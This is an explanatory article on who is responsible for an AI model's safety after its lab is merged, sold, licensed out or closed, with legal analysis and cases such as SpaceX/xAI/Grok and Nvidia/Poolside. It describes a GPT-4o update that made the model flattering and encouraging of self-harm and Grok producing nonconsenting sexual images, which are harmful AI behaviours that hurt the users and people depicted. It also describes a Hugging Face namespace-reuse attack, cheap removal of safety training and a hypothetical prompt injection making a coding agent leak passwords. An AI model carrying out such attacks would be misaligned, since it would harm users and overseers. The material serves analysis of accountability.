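# Who is responsible for an AI model's safety after it passes to a new owner

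## What changes hands when a model gets a new owner

An AI model in use normally has a steward, the person or organisation that currently maintains it and decides who gets access, when to update it, what to warn users about and when to withdraw it. At first the steward is usually the company that trained the model, but this may change if the lab merges, is sold, loses most of its staff to a larger rival, moves products between subsidiaries or goes out of business. People tend to keep using the models the lab had already released. Who looks after those models then depends largely on how people get them and on what the new owner, if there is one, received.

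### Hosted models and open-weight models

A model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. There can be billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model or change it by training it further on new data, which engineers call fine-tuning.

Developers usually release models in families, successive models under one name. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* mentions several, including Meta's Llama, Nvidia's Nemotron and Poolside's Laguna. The name does not reliably show who is in charge. ESM, a family of language models that learn from protein sequences, began at Meta. In August 2023 Meta disbanded the team of about a dozen scientists behind it, and the team's leader, Alexander Rives, founded a start-up called EvolutionaryScale (Goldman,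 *Meta axed his AI biology research team*, 2024). That company's team later joined Biohub, a non-profit medical research organisation founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, according to *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction*, a notice from the start-up's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer. By June 2026 Biohub had released the next ESM models, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026). The ESM name has therefore passed through three organisations in about three years, and the older models kept working throughout.

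Models reach the public in two main ways. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and people use it through an app or through a programming interface, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, typically from a model repository such as Hugging Face. An open-weight model may not be fully open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Open-weight models are widely used. By Mozilla's count, they made up eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models, though this covers only traffic that goes through OpenRouter.

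A developer that hosts a model can monitor use, limit how fast people send requests, spot unusual activity, cut off users, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all these powers over that copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update made the hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

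A company can publish the weights of a closed model later, but it cannot close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A new owner can therefore reverse the previous owner's decision to withhold weights, but not a decision to publish them.

Fennick Labs, an invented lab that returns in later examples, has two models. Fennick Chat is hosted, and several hundred businesses pay to use it. Fennick Open is a smaller open-weight model that Fennick put on a repository two years ago. Strangers have since downloaded it, altered it and uploaded it again under other names. This arrangement is common. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 and kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, to itself.

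### What a steward does for safety

A steward's safety work starts with testing whether the model can help with something dangerous, both before release and after each significant change. Fennick Chat is easier to test than Fennick Open, because customers will use the same system that Fennick tests, while other people will alter Fennick Open. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and they conclude that a clean test of the original is weak evidence about modified versions. Tse and colleagues accordingly want developers to test for the worst that a skilled and well-funded group could do with the weights.

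After release, the steward watches for misuse and filters the model's inputs and outputs. A provider can do both for a hosted model. Filters can accompany an open-weight model too, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone who runs it can switch them off. Faults are also easier to fix in a hosted model. Fennick can repair Fennick Chat for all its customers in an afternoon, but a corrected version of Fennick Open helps only those downstream users (people and companies that use, adapt or build on someone else's model) who hear about it and install it.

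A steward also handles paperwork, which is easy to neglect after a sale. This includes warning users about known faults, taking in incident reports and passing on the serious ones, and writing and enforcing the use policy, the list of forbidden uses that comes with a contract or licence. These jobs need someone to monitor incoming messages.

Finally, the new owner can retire the model. When a provider shuts down a hosted model, applications that depend on it have to switch to another, and the provider strongly influences which one they choose. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examines 3,933 such switches in open-source applications. Of the 2,236 where the programmers named the new model, only 8% went to a different provider, and most of the rest took the successor that the old provider had designated. Just 11% of the code changes added any line that tested or evaluated the result. A new owner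 who retired Fennick Chat in favour of its own product would therefore be choosing the replacement for most customers, and few of them would test it.

### Seven things that can move separately

The sale of a model can involve at least seven items: the weights, the rights to them, the training data and records, the staff, the customer contracts, the accounts and domain names, and the brand. Some may be transferred without the others.

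A model's weights and the rights to them are the parts most often separated, because copying a file does not confer the power to license it. Coqui, a start-up that made voice-cloning models, closed around the turn of 2024 and stopped maintaining its code. Its best-known model, *XTTS-v2*, is still on Hugging Face under a Coqui licence that bars commercial use, but the company that could have given permission is gone. When a company called Vokra republished the weights in another format, it warned in its notes to *xtts v2* that the ban still applied and that it had no power to lift it. A user posting as juang3d had already asked, in *Is XTTS absolutely dead?*, whether anyone could still sell a commercial licence, adding: "I wonder who is responsible of such license".

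The records that come with a model are easy to undervalue. They include the training data, safety test results, logs of past incidents and unmodified copies of old versions. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a modified model's output is the joint work of its developer and whoever modified it. Investigators can run the base model again to see whether a harmful answer comes from the original or from later changes, but only if someone has kept a copy. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted regulators to require transparency measures that keep critical information flowing along the supply chain. A buyer that takes the weights without the test results interrupts that flow near its start.

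Staff hold knowledge that nobody wrote down, and they can move to a new owner without the product. In early 2026, OpenAI bought Weights.gg, a small service where users shared tools for cloning voices. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bought a voice cloning startup famous for celebrity imitations* (2026), Weights.gg said goodbye to its users on April 1, and its team now works in various groups at OpenAI, which has no plans for a similar product. OpenAI had no evident way to recall users' tools that people had already copied.

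The accounts and domain names that come with a model matter for safety because software often finds a model by the name of the account that published it. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* describes an attack demonstrated by security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42. When a model moves to a new organisation after an acquisition, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. But if the old account is then deleted, a stranger can register its name and upload a different model under the same title. The redirect then stops, and programs that use the old address fetch the stranger's file. Unit 42 demonstrated this with names it re-registered itself, and also found such orphaned models in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues. Google has since begun scanning daily for deleted authors. A new owner of Fennick Open can guard against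 this attack by keeping the old account, even if it drops the brand.

The break-up of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, in July 2025 split most of these items between two companies within days, separating people who had led the work on the technology from its customers. Google paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology and for the services of the chief executive, a co-founder and part of the research team, without taking a stake, according to ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal*. Cognition, another start-up, then bought the company that remained. *Cognition's acquisition of Windsurf* (Wu, 2025), by Cognition's chief executive, says the purchase included the product, the intellectual property, the trademark and brand, more than 350 business customers and the remaining employees.

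### Kinds of transfer

The table sets out what normally moves in each kind of transfer. Contracts can and do depart from it.

| Kind of transfer | Weights | Rights in the weights | Training data and records | Staff | Customer contracts | Accounts and domain names | Brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the whole company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes, unless a contract lets the customer leave | Yes | Yes |
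| Asset sale | If listed | If listed | If listed | Those the buyer hires | If listed, often with the customer's consent | If listed | If listed |
| Licence-and-hire deal | A copy | Permission to use only | Sometimes a copy | Most, or only the leaders and some researchers | No | No | No |
| Handover to a foundation or volunteers | Yes, often public already | Sometimes | Seldom | A few, as contributors | No | Often to a foundation, seldom to volunteers | Often to a foundation, seldom to volunteers |
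| Reorganisation within a group | Yes | Yes, or an internal licence | Yes | Usually | Usually, after reassignment | Usually | Usually |
| Closure | Public copies remain; hosted models go offline | Stay with the remains of the company until sold | Often lost | Disperse | End | Lapse or sit unattended | Falls out of use |

When a buyer acquires a whole company, as SpaceX did with xAI, the developer of the Grok models, the company keeps what it owns and only the people in charge change. Lawyers call this a change of control, and some customer contracts can be ended because of it. In an asset sale, the buyer gets only the assets listed in the agreement, and the rest stay with the seller. In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires most of its staff, or only its leaders and some of its researchers, without buying the start-up. Google hired only Windsurf's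 leaders and some of its researchers, while Nvidia's 2026 deal with Poolside covers most of the engineers, according to Inc. Russia.

Software handovers have a longer history than model handovers. *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects, in which control passed from one company to open governance. Code is easier to hand over than a trained model because newcomers can read and repair it. Idiap, a Swiss research institute, maintains *coqui-ai-TTS*, a working version of Coqui's code that can load XTTS-v2. Idiap can fix the code around the model's weights, but Coqui's terms still apply to the weights themselves.

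If a large company strikes a licence-and-hire deal with Fennick, it gets a copy of both models and the engineers who tested them. Fennick keeps the customers of Fennick Chat, the repository account for Fennick Open and the legal rights in both, but it may have no one left who remembers why a particular filter is there.

### Responsibility follows control

In his July 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. A model developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A repository controls what it displays about a model's origin and which files it checks. A product builder controls which data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval, and users control deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to Drupal,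 which is not to blame if somebody runs a fraudulent website on its code but does control how it responds to reported security holes. Its security team prepares a fix and tells site owners to upgrade. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) similarly separates the roles of model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers.

The principle suits transfers because it is based first on who can act now, and not only on who trained the model or whose name is on it. Whoever runs the servers for Fennick Chat can monitor it, patch it and shut it down, so they should be responsible for it. The principle fits the licence-and-hire deal less well, because Fennick still runs the servers but has lost the people who knew how to run them safely, and the company that now employs those people has no say over the service.

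Fennick Open shows the principle's main weakness, which is that nobody controls the copies after an open-weight release. Buytaert concedes that for a sufficiently dangerous model, release "could be the last moment anyone had meaningful control", and would base the developer's responsibility on the decision to release. This works well enough while the developer is still around, but less well when the people who made the decision have sold or closed the company and the buyer had no part in it. Moving responsibility to downstream users is also difficult. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) observe that those who modify models are numerous and often know only part of how the original was made. They expect that rules on the original developers will be needed as well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is unclear who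 should be held accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes, and Tse and colleagues also leave the question open.

A buyer of Fennick Open still has some control. It can post a warning on the repository page, publish a repaired version or take the page down, though copies of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 kept circulating after its original page was gone. Under Buytaert's principle, the buyer would be responsible for whether it took those steps. On a strict reading, only the people who run the existing copies would be responsible for what those copies do.

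## What a buyer inherits in a merger or an asset sale

Buytaert's principle assigns responsibility to whoever can act now, but courts usually start with the company that supplied the product, then ask whether its liability passed to the business's new owner under the rules of successor liability. Judges developed these rules in cases about ladders, presses and other machinery, so applying them to AI models largely means reasoning by analogy. Statutes for developers of the most advanced models apply alongside these rules and define the responsible company in their own ways.

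### Merger, subsidiary or asset sale

In a full merger, two companies become one, and the survivor takes on everything the other owed. Under Section 259 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies, creditors can enforce the debts, liabilities and duties of both companies against the survivor as if it had incurred them itself. The buyer cannot exclude a model it doesn't want. If a model that the absorbed company released two years ago hurts somebody next month, that person can sue the survivor, whether or not it knew about the fault.

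Buyers often prefer to keep the target as a separate subsidiary. A common method is the triangular merger, in which the buyer creates an empty company and merges it with the target. The target's liabilities stay in the resulting subsidiary, and the buyer, as its shareholder, can normally lose no more than it invested.

A plaintiff has two main ways past this shield. A court can "pierce the veil" and ignore the separation between the companies, but judges do so sparingly, typically where the parent underfunded the subsidiary, mixed their accounts or used it for fraud. A parent can also be liable for its own acts. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about the clean-up of a polluted chemical site, the US Supreme Court held that a parent would be directly liable if it had run the plant's polluting operations itself. The court also presumed that people with posts at both companies are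 acting for the subsidiary when they do its work. By analogy, the subsidiary's separate status would not protect a parent that chose to remove a model's safeguards, but the plaintiff would have to show that the parent made that choice.

In an asset sale, the seller normally keeps its debts. The usual justification is that the seller has received a fair price, so its creditors can collect from the sale money. That works for people who already have a claim, but someone the model harms three years later may find that the seller has paid the money out to its shareholders and dissolved.

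US courts therefore make exceptions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of case law that judges often follow, lists four in its section 12:

- Assumption. The buyer agreed to take on the liability. Purchase agreements normally list the liabilities that the buyer accepts, and a loosely worded list can cover earlier releases.
- Fraud. The seller transferred its assets to escape its creditors, for example by selling its models cheaply to a friendly company just before a large judgment.
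- De facto merger. The deal is an asset sale on paper but works like a merger. Courts check whether the seller's shareholders received shares in the buyer, whether staff and operations carried on, and whether the seller soon wound up.
- Mere continuation. The buyer is the old company in a new shell, with the same owners and directors.

An AI start-up's asset sale comes close to a de facto merger if its owners take shares in the buyer, its engineers all move to the buyer and the remaining company closes. A buyer that pays cash is less likely to inherit the start-up's liabilities, since many courts will not find a de facto merger unless the old shareholders have a stake in the new business.

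Some states add the product-line rule. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man fell from a defective ladder after its maker had sold the business and dissolved. The buyer was making the same ladders under the same name. The Supreme Court of California held the buyer liable because the sale had nearly destroyed the man's claim against the original maker, because the buyer could spread the cost of such injuries, and because a company that benefits from the old name's goodwill should also bear its burdens. Courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Washington and New Mexico have adopted versions of the rule. Most states and the Restatement have rejected it. Opponents object that the buyer neither made the product nor earned anything from selling it, and that small manufacturers would be hard to sell if every buyer had to insure against injuries from decades of old products.

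The rule could suit model families, because a buyer that releases the next Fennick Open under the old name is plainly trading on the seller's goodwill. The rule would probably not help a plaintiff while the seller is still in business and able to pay.

In the United States, courts must first decide whether a model is a product. The Restatement defines products as tangible goods, and includes other things only where people distribute and use them in a similar way. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot go ahead where they concerned the app's design, but not the ideas in its answers. That was an early ruling by one trial court. Open weights are a harder case because they come without an app.

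### The buyer's own duty to warn

Section 13 of the Restatement gives the buyer in an asset sale its own duty to warn people about the seller's earlier products, even where none of the exceptions applies. The duty arises if the buyer has a continuing relationship with the products' purchasers and a reasonable company in its place would give a warning. The relationship can be maintenance, repair, or something similar that brings the buyer an actual or potential economic advantage. Whether a warning is reasonable depends on four further conditions. The table applies the whole test to a company that has bought Fennick's two models.

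| Condition | Fennick Chat (hosted) | Fennick Open (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| A continuing relationship that benefits the buyer | Met, since customers now pay the buyer | Doubtful for free downloads, stronger if the buyer sells support |
| The buyer knows, or should know, of a substantial risk | Usually met, since logs and complaints reach the buyer | Depends on whether the buyer took over the test records and reads incident reports |
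| The buyer can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the risk | Met for business customers, not for those customers' own users | Mostly not met, unless people had to register before downloading |
| The warning can reach them, and they can act on it | Met by email or a notice in the app | Partly met by a notice on the repository page, which automatic downloads bypass |
| The risk justifies the burden | Usually met, since an email is cheap | Met for a posted notice, less clearly for tracing altered copies |

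The duty to warn is therefore strongest for the hosted model, Fennick Chat, where it is least needed because the buyer runs the model after the sale and a plaintiff can sue it over the answers it supplies. For Fennick Open, a warning might be the only thing the buyer can offer, but several parts of the test for the duty are unmet or doubtful.

The knowledge condition could also tempt a buyer not to acquire the test results. The words "should know" limit that temptation, because a court can consider what a careful buyer would have found out. Section 13 requires only a warning, and the Restatement makes a company liable over a recall only if it fails to take reasonable care in one that a government order requires or that it starts voluntarily.

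Deliberate misuse falls almost entirely outside this duty. If someone uses a model to make a fake nude image of a neighbour, that person already knows what the model can do, and the neighbour has no relationship with the steward, so a warning would help nobody. It is also uncertain whether humiliation without bodily injury would count as the "harm to persons or property" that the section covers.

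### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law. It replaces rules from 1985. As before, an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data they do not use for work.

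Article 4 of the directive defines software as a product. The recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, mention AI systems by name and include software accessed over the cloud. Fennick Chat and Fennick Open can therefore both be products in the EU. American courts have not settled whether software is a product.

The directive has no rule on corporate successors, so what passes in a merger or an asset sale depends on national law, which varies. Under section 25 of Germany's Commercial Code, a buyer that carries on a business under its old trading name is generally liable for the previous owner's business debts, unless the parties have publicly excluded this. A buyer can also become a manufacturer in its own right, because the directive's definition includes any company that presents itself as the maker by putting its own name or trademark on a product. A buyer that renames Fennick Chat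 after itself could therefore count as its manufacturer.

The new directive makes a manufacturer's control over a product after sale matter much more. Under the 1985 rules, a producer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that this was within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so the steward of a hosted model clearly has it. The steward of an open-weight model can publish a fix, but the recitals excuse a manufacturer when the product's owner does not install one.

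An asset sale seems to leave a gap in liability. Once Fennick has sold its models, it can no longer update them, so it no longer controls them. The buyer can update them, but it may not count as a manufacturer if it keeps the Fennick name and changes nothing. On this reading, nobody is liable under the directive for failing to provide a safety update that was needed after the sale, although Fennick is still liable for faults that existed before it. A court might close the gap by treating the buyer's running of the service as a new supply.

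A buyer that changes the model is easier to hold liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if the original risk assessment did not foresee it, if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type, and if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Removing a model's safety training would very likely qualify, whoever did it. The modifier can defend itself by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not change, but this will be hard with AI because further training can change weights throughout the model.

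The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Open-weight models do not automatically qualify. Many have licences that restrict use, while the directive describes open-source software as free to use, modify and redistribute. The recitals give supplying software for a price or in exchange for personal data as examples of commercial activity. It is unclear whether a company acts commercially when it gives a model away to attract paying customers. A volunteer who republishes the weights as a hobby has a stronger claim to the exemption.

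The directive applies to products that suppliers place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to cover earlier ones. If a model already on the market by that date injures somebody in 2029, the old rules apply, along with the old dispute over whether software without a physical carrier is a product.

According to the new directive's recitals, when an update or an AI system's continued learning substantially modifies a product, the modified product reaches the market at the time of the change. A buyer that retrains Fennick Chat in 2027 may therefore bring it under the new directive, while a buyer that leaves it unchanged may keep it under the old one. It is also unclear whether a hosted model reaches the market once, at launch, or again with each new customer. Under EU product law, the date generally depends on the individual item rather than the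 product type, but a hosted service has no obvious individual items.

### One harm under three kinds of deal

Suppose a company called Halden buys Fennick's business in January 2027. Fennick's tests had shown that Fennick Open sometimes gets children's medicine doses wrong, but nobody told the public. In June, an assistant that a clinic built on Fennick Open in 2025 tells a parent to give ten times the right dose, and the child needs hospital treatment. The family can sue the clinic regardless of the deal, but whether it also has a claim against Fennick or Halden depends on how the deal was structured.

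If Fennick merged into Halden, the family can sue Halden as if Halden had released the model. Halden can argue that the model was not defective, that weights are not a product, or that the clinic was at fault, but it cannot defend itself by arguing that Fennick released the model.

If Halden kept Fennick as a subsidiary, the family's claim is against Fennick, and they can collect from whatever money and insurance Fennick has. To reach Halden, the family would have to pierce the corporate veil or show that Halden itself made the relevant decision, for instance by ordering Fennick in March to keep the dosing fault off the repository page.

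If Halden bought only the assets, the family's claim is again first against Fennick, which may have closed. To hold Halden liable, the family would look for an exception. They could argue that the sale was a de facto merger if Halden paid in its own shares and Fennick then closed. In California, they could also try the product-line rule if Halden had released a new Fennick Open. Halden may also have had its own duty to warn, since it took over the test records and so knew of the danger. But it had no contract with the clinic and might not have known that the clinic existed. The family's case would be much stronger if the clinic had bought a support plan from Halden.

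In the EU, the 1985 rules apply to Fennick Open because it was released before the start date, unless somebody substantially modified the model after that date. Under any of the three deals, Fennick's former owners may have promised to reimburse Halden for such claims. That promise would determine whether the buyer or the seller bears the cost, but it would not limit what the child can claim.

If the dose had come from Fennick Chat, the form of the deal would matter less. After either a merger or an asset sale, Halden would have been running the servers in June and would have given the answer itself. Another company would stand between Halden and the family only under the subsidiary structure.

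### SpaceX, xAI and Grok

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought his AI company, xAI, and made it a subsidiary in February 2026. xAI had owned the social network X since March 2025. Governments had already acted against xAI over its chatbot, Grok. Virginia later alleged in a lawsuit that Grok offered image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, and that by January people were using it to make realistic fake sexual images of real people, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. On January 16 California sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. More than 30 state attorneys general, including New Mexico's, also wrote to the company that month.

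SpaceX and xAI signed their merger agreement on January 31. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), an empty SpaceX subsidiary merged into xAI, and xAI then merged into a second SpaceX subsidiary, which took the name X.AI Holdings LLC. The agreement leaves the effects to Nevada's merger statute, which gives the surviving entity all the liabilities of the companies that merged into it. xAI's existing liabilities therefore passed to the LLC, which SpaceX owns. A buyer would normally ask the target to warrant that it has disclosed its lawsuits, but xAI's warranties cover its organisation, share capital and authority to sign. This is less surprising given that Musk controlled both companies.

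Three days after the deal closed, Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) reported that its structure protected SpaceX from xAI's legal liabilities and avoided the early repayment of billions of dollars of debt. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer at Hughes Hubbard & Reed, told Reuters that in such a deal "no prior liabilities of the target necessarily become liabilities of the parent". This is the ordinary rule, but it applies only to liabilities from before the deal and does not cover anything SpaceX itself did with Grok afterwards.

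SpaceX treated Grok's legal risks as its own when it prepared to sell shares to the public. In April, Satter, Wang and Dastin, reporting for Reuters, quoted a draft filing in which the company warned that inquiries into Grok's images could expose it to lawsuits, liability and the loss of markets. They could not establish whether regulators might shut out SpaceX as a whole or only xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June, includes xAI's past results in SpaceX's accounts. In August the company recorded $354 million for litigation losses it considered probable, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, reported that the legal costs the company described arose from privacy and intellectual-property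 disputes as well as Grok's sexual images.

None of this is an admission that SpaceX owes the money. A parent's consolidated accounts include its subsidiaries' losses whether or not the parent is legally liable for them. The phrase "our AI products" in the draft is weak evidence of liability, since the June filing defines "our" to include subsidiaries. The subsidiary's separate legal status limits what a court can take from SpaceX directly, but SpaceX's shareholders still lose money if the subsidiary pays.

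Musk then folded xAI further into SpaceX. He said in May that it would stop being a separate company, and on July 6 it took the name SpaceXAI (Moon 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October he renamed it SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). A new name does not transfer any liabilities, but a legal merger of the subsidiary into SpaceX would transfer all of them to SpaceX and end the liability shield. Scripps News still described SpaceXSI as a subsidiary in November, so such a merger does not appear to have happened.

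Baltimore sued xAI in March under the city's consumer-protection law (Stempel, 2026, *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’*). The law firm Lieff Cabraser filed a class action on behalf of minors. In July, xAI sued a user, alleging that he broke its terms of service by turning ordinary photographs into sexual images. On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI, among others.

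New Mexico followed on December 1 with an 83-page complaint in a state court in Santa Fe. Published lists of the defendants differ. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) lists only Musk, xAI and X Corp. Faisal's *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (2026) has the fullest list, which adds SpaceX, X Payments LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) also includes SpaceX.

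The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexual images of New Mexicans, adults and children, without their consent. It says the defendants designed, marketed and deployed Grok without adequate safeguards, despite repeated warnings from employees, testers and users. It also says they advertised "spicy" content that rival models refused to make, while presenting Grok and X as safe. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026), the state also alleges that the company tried to make such material more likely when it updated the model. The six claims include unfair and unconscionable trade practices, misuse of children's data, unjust enrichment and public nuisance. New Mexico wants a permanent injunction, the defendants' profits from the conduct and $5,000 for each wilful violation of its Unfair Practices Act.

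The companies had not commented on New Mexico's suit when it was first reported. In a press statement about the Virginia and Oregon suits, SpaceXSI called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", said it had acted promptly to tighten protections after "bad actors" misused the image tool, and argued that people who make such material should be prosecuted. Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). No court has yet ruled on New Mexico's allegations.

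New Mexico's claims depend largely on what each defendant did itself, so the merger structure will not settle the case against SpaceX. The timing may matter more, because Grok's image tools reached all users, and the first scandal broke, before SpaceX owned xAI. To hold SpaceX liable for that period, the state would have to overcome the subsidiary's separate legal status. For the months since February, it could try to prove that SpaceX took part in marketing Grok or deciding on its safeguards. Musk's double role could help SpaceX here, because a court following *Bestfoods* would presume that he was acting for the AI subsidiary in decisions about Grok. Bot Mutiny noted that the state's announcement does not give dates for the warnings.

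Musk's position is weaker than SpaceX's, because an executive who personally takes part in unlawful conduct can be liable for it no matter which company he was acting for. The merger matters least to the injunction New Mexico wants, because it concerns how Grok operates from now on, and whichever company runs the service would have to comply.

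## Deals that license the technology and hire the staff

After a licence-and-hire deal, the start-up is still a separate company with its own models, customers and legal duties, although the people who built the models may now work for a larger firm. By contrast, SpaceX bought xAI, so it owns the company responsible for Grok.

### How the deals work

The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up still owns the technology and can license it to others. The larger firm makes job offers directly to the staff. It pays the licence fee to the start-up, which can pass it on to its investors, so they get roughly what they would have received by selling their shares. The larger firm sometimes also invests in what is left of the start-up.

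These deals are attractive partly because they can avoid merger review. In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust agencies of large purchases of shares or assets and then wait before completing them. The agencies can treat an exclusive licence as the purchase of an asset, but generally not a non-exclusive one, and a company can hire people without notifying the agencies. Lawmakers have criticised the deals as a way to avoid the rules, Asianet Newsable reported, and in March 2026 the head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division called them a "red flag".

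The larger firm can also leave behind whatever it doesn't want. When Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection AI, it told the British competition regulator that it had no interest in a second chatbot, the chatbot's users or another trademark. Inflection's steward owed those users most of its safety work.

### The duty stays and the people leave

Suppose that, in the case of the child who received ten times the right dose of medicine, Halden had licensed Fennick's technology in January 2027 and hired 40 of its 45 engineers instead of buying the business.

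The family can still sue the clinic and Fennick, which released the model, but it has few legal grounds for suing Halden. Successor liability is hard to argue when the original company still exists and owns the model. Halden also has no dealings with Fennick's customers, so it probably does not have the duty to warn that a buyer in an asset sale can have.

The engineers who found the dosing fault now work for Halden. They know how serious it is and perhaps how to fix it, but they can no longer log in to Fennick's repository account, and their old confidentiality agreements may stop them from publishing what they learned at Fennick. The five engineers still at Fennick can post a warning in ten minutes, but they may not know that the test was ever run.

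Losing its staff would not give Fennick a defence. A court could well find it careless to keep offering a model after letting go of everyone who could maintain it. But a family that won in court could collect only what Fennick can pay, and Fennick may already have passed the licence fee to its investors. American fraudulent-transfer laws let creditors recover some payouts that left a company without reasonable means to meet its debts. The family would have to prove that this happened and then pursue the investors, who could answer that Fennick kept a sensible reserve.

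### Nvidia and Poolside

Poolside makes AI models that write software. In an August 2026 letter, it told investors that Nvidia would pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Model Factory, the system Poolside uses to train and test its models, and would offer jobs to 109 Poolside staff. Nvidia would also invest $1 billion in Poolside, at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money. Dina (2026) reported these terms in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, after the newsletter Newcomer broke the story. Poolside's three founders are staying. They told investors that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". An acquihire is the purchase of a company for its staff. Poolside plans to pay out the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027.

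The 109 people are nearly everyone who built the models. Eiso Kant, one of the founders, had said in a recent interview that fewer than 115 people, including him, worked in engineering and research, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. The arrangement is the reverse of Windsurf's, since the founders stay and the staff have the offers. The founders can still sign contracts and set priorities, but they would need to hire before they could do much retraining.

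Poolside explains the deal mostly in terms of computing power. According to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026), Poolside had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips, but missed the deadline and lost the cluster. Engineers who accept Nvidia's job offers will work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models.

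Poolside had released its newest open-weight model a month before. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026), dated July 21, calls it the third Laguna model in three months. The weights are on Hugging Face, which made its own deal with Nvidia, Fortune (2026) reported later in August.

Poolside does not appear to have said who will look after the Laguna models now. The passages of the investor letter that Latent Space published do not cover this, and the founders wrote that they were "not ready to share the updated vision" for the company. AI Engineer's *Poolside*, a company profile checked on August 28, still listed Laguna among the company's offerings, while noting reports that Poolside had stopped building frontier models. Poolside's silence is weak evidence of neglect, because developers often promise no support for weights they release for free, and the Apache 2.0 licence on Laguna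 M.1 supplies the model "as is". With $1 billion of new money, Poolside can also afford to rebuild a team.

Support matters for these models because they work as coding agents, which run commands on a user's computer. If a researcher found that instructions hidden in a file could make Laguna send out passwords, Poolside could retrain the model with Model Factory, which it still has, as long as it has people who know how to run the system. Poolside published complete records of the benchmark runs behind its scores for Laguna S 2.1, so outsiders can study them without asking anyone. But those benchmarks measure skill at coding and using tools, so they provide little evidence of whether the model resists that kind of attack.

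Poolside's business customers are better placed than people who downloaded the weights. Poolside sells them a platform that runs agents inside their own security systems, and the licence to Nvidia does not release Poolside from any support it promised in those contracts.

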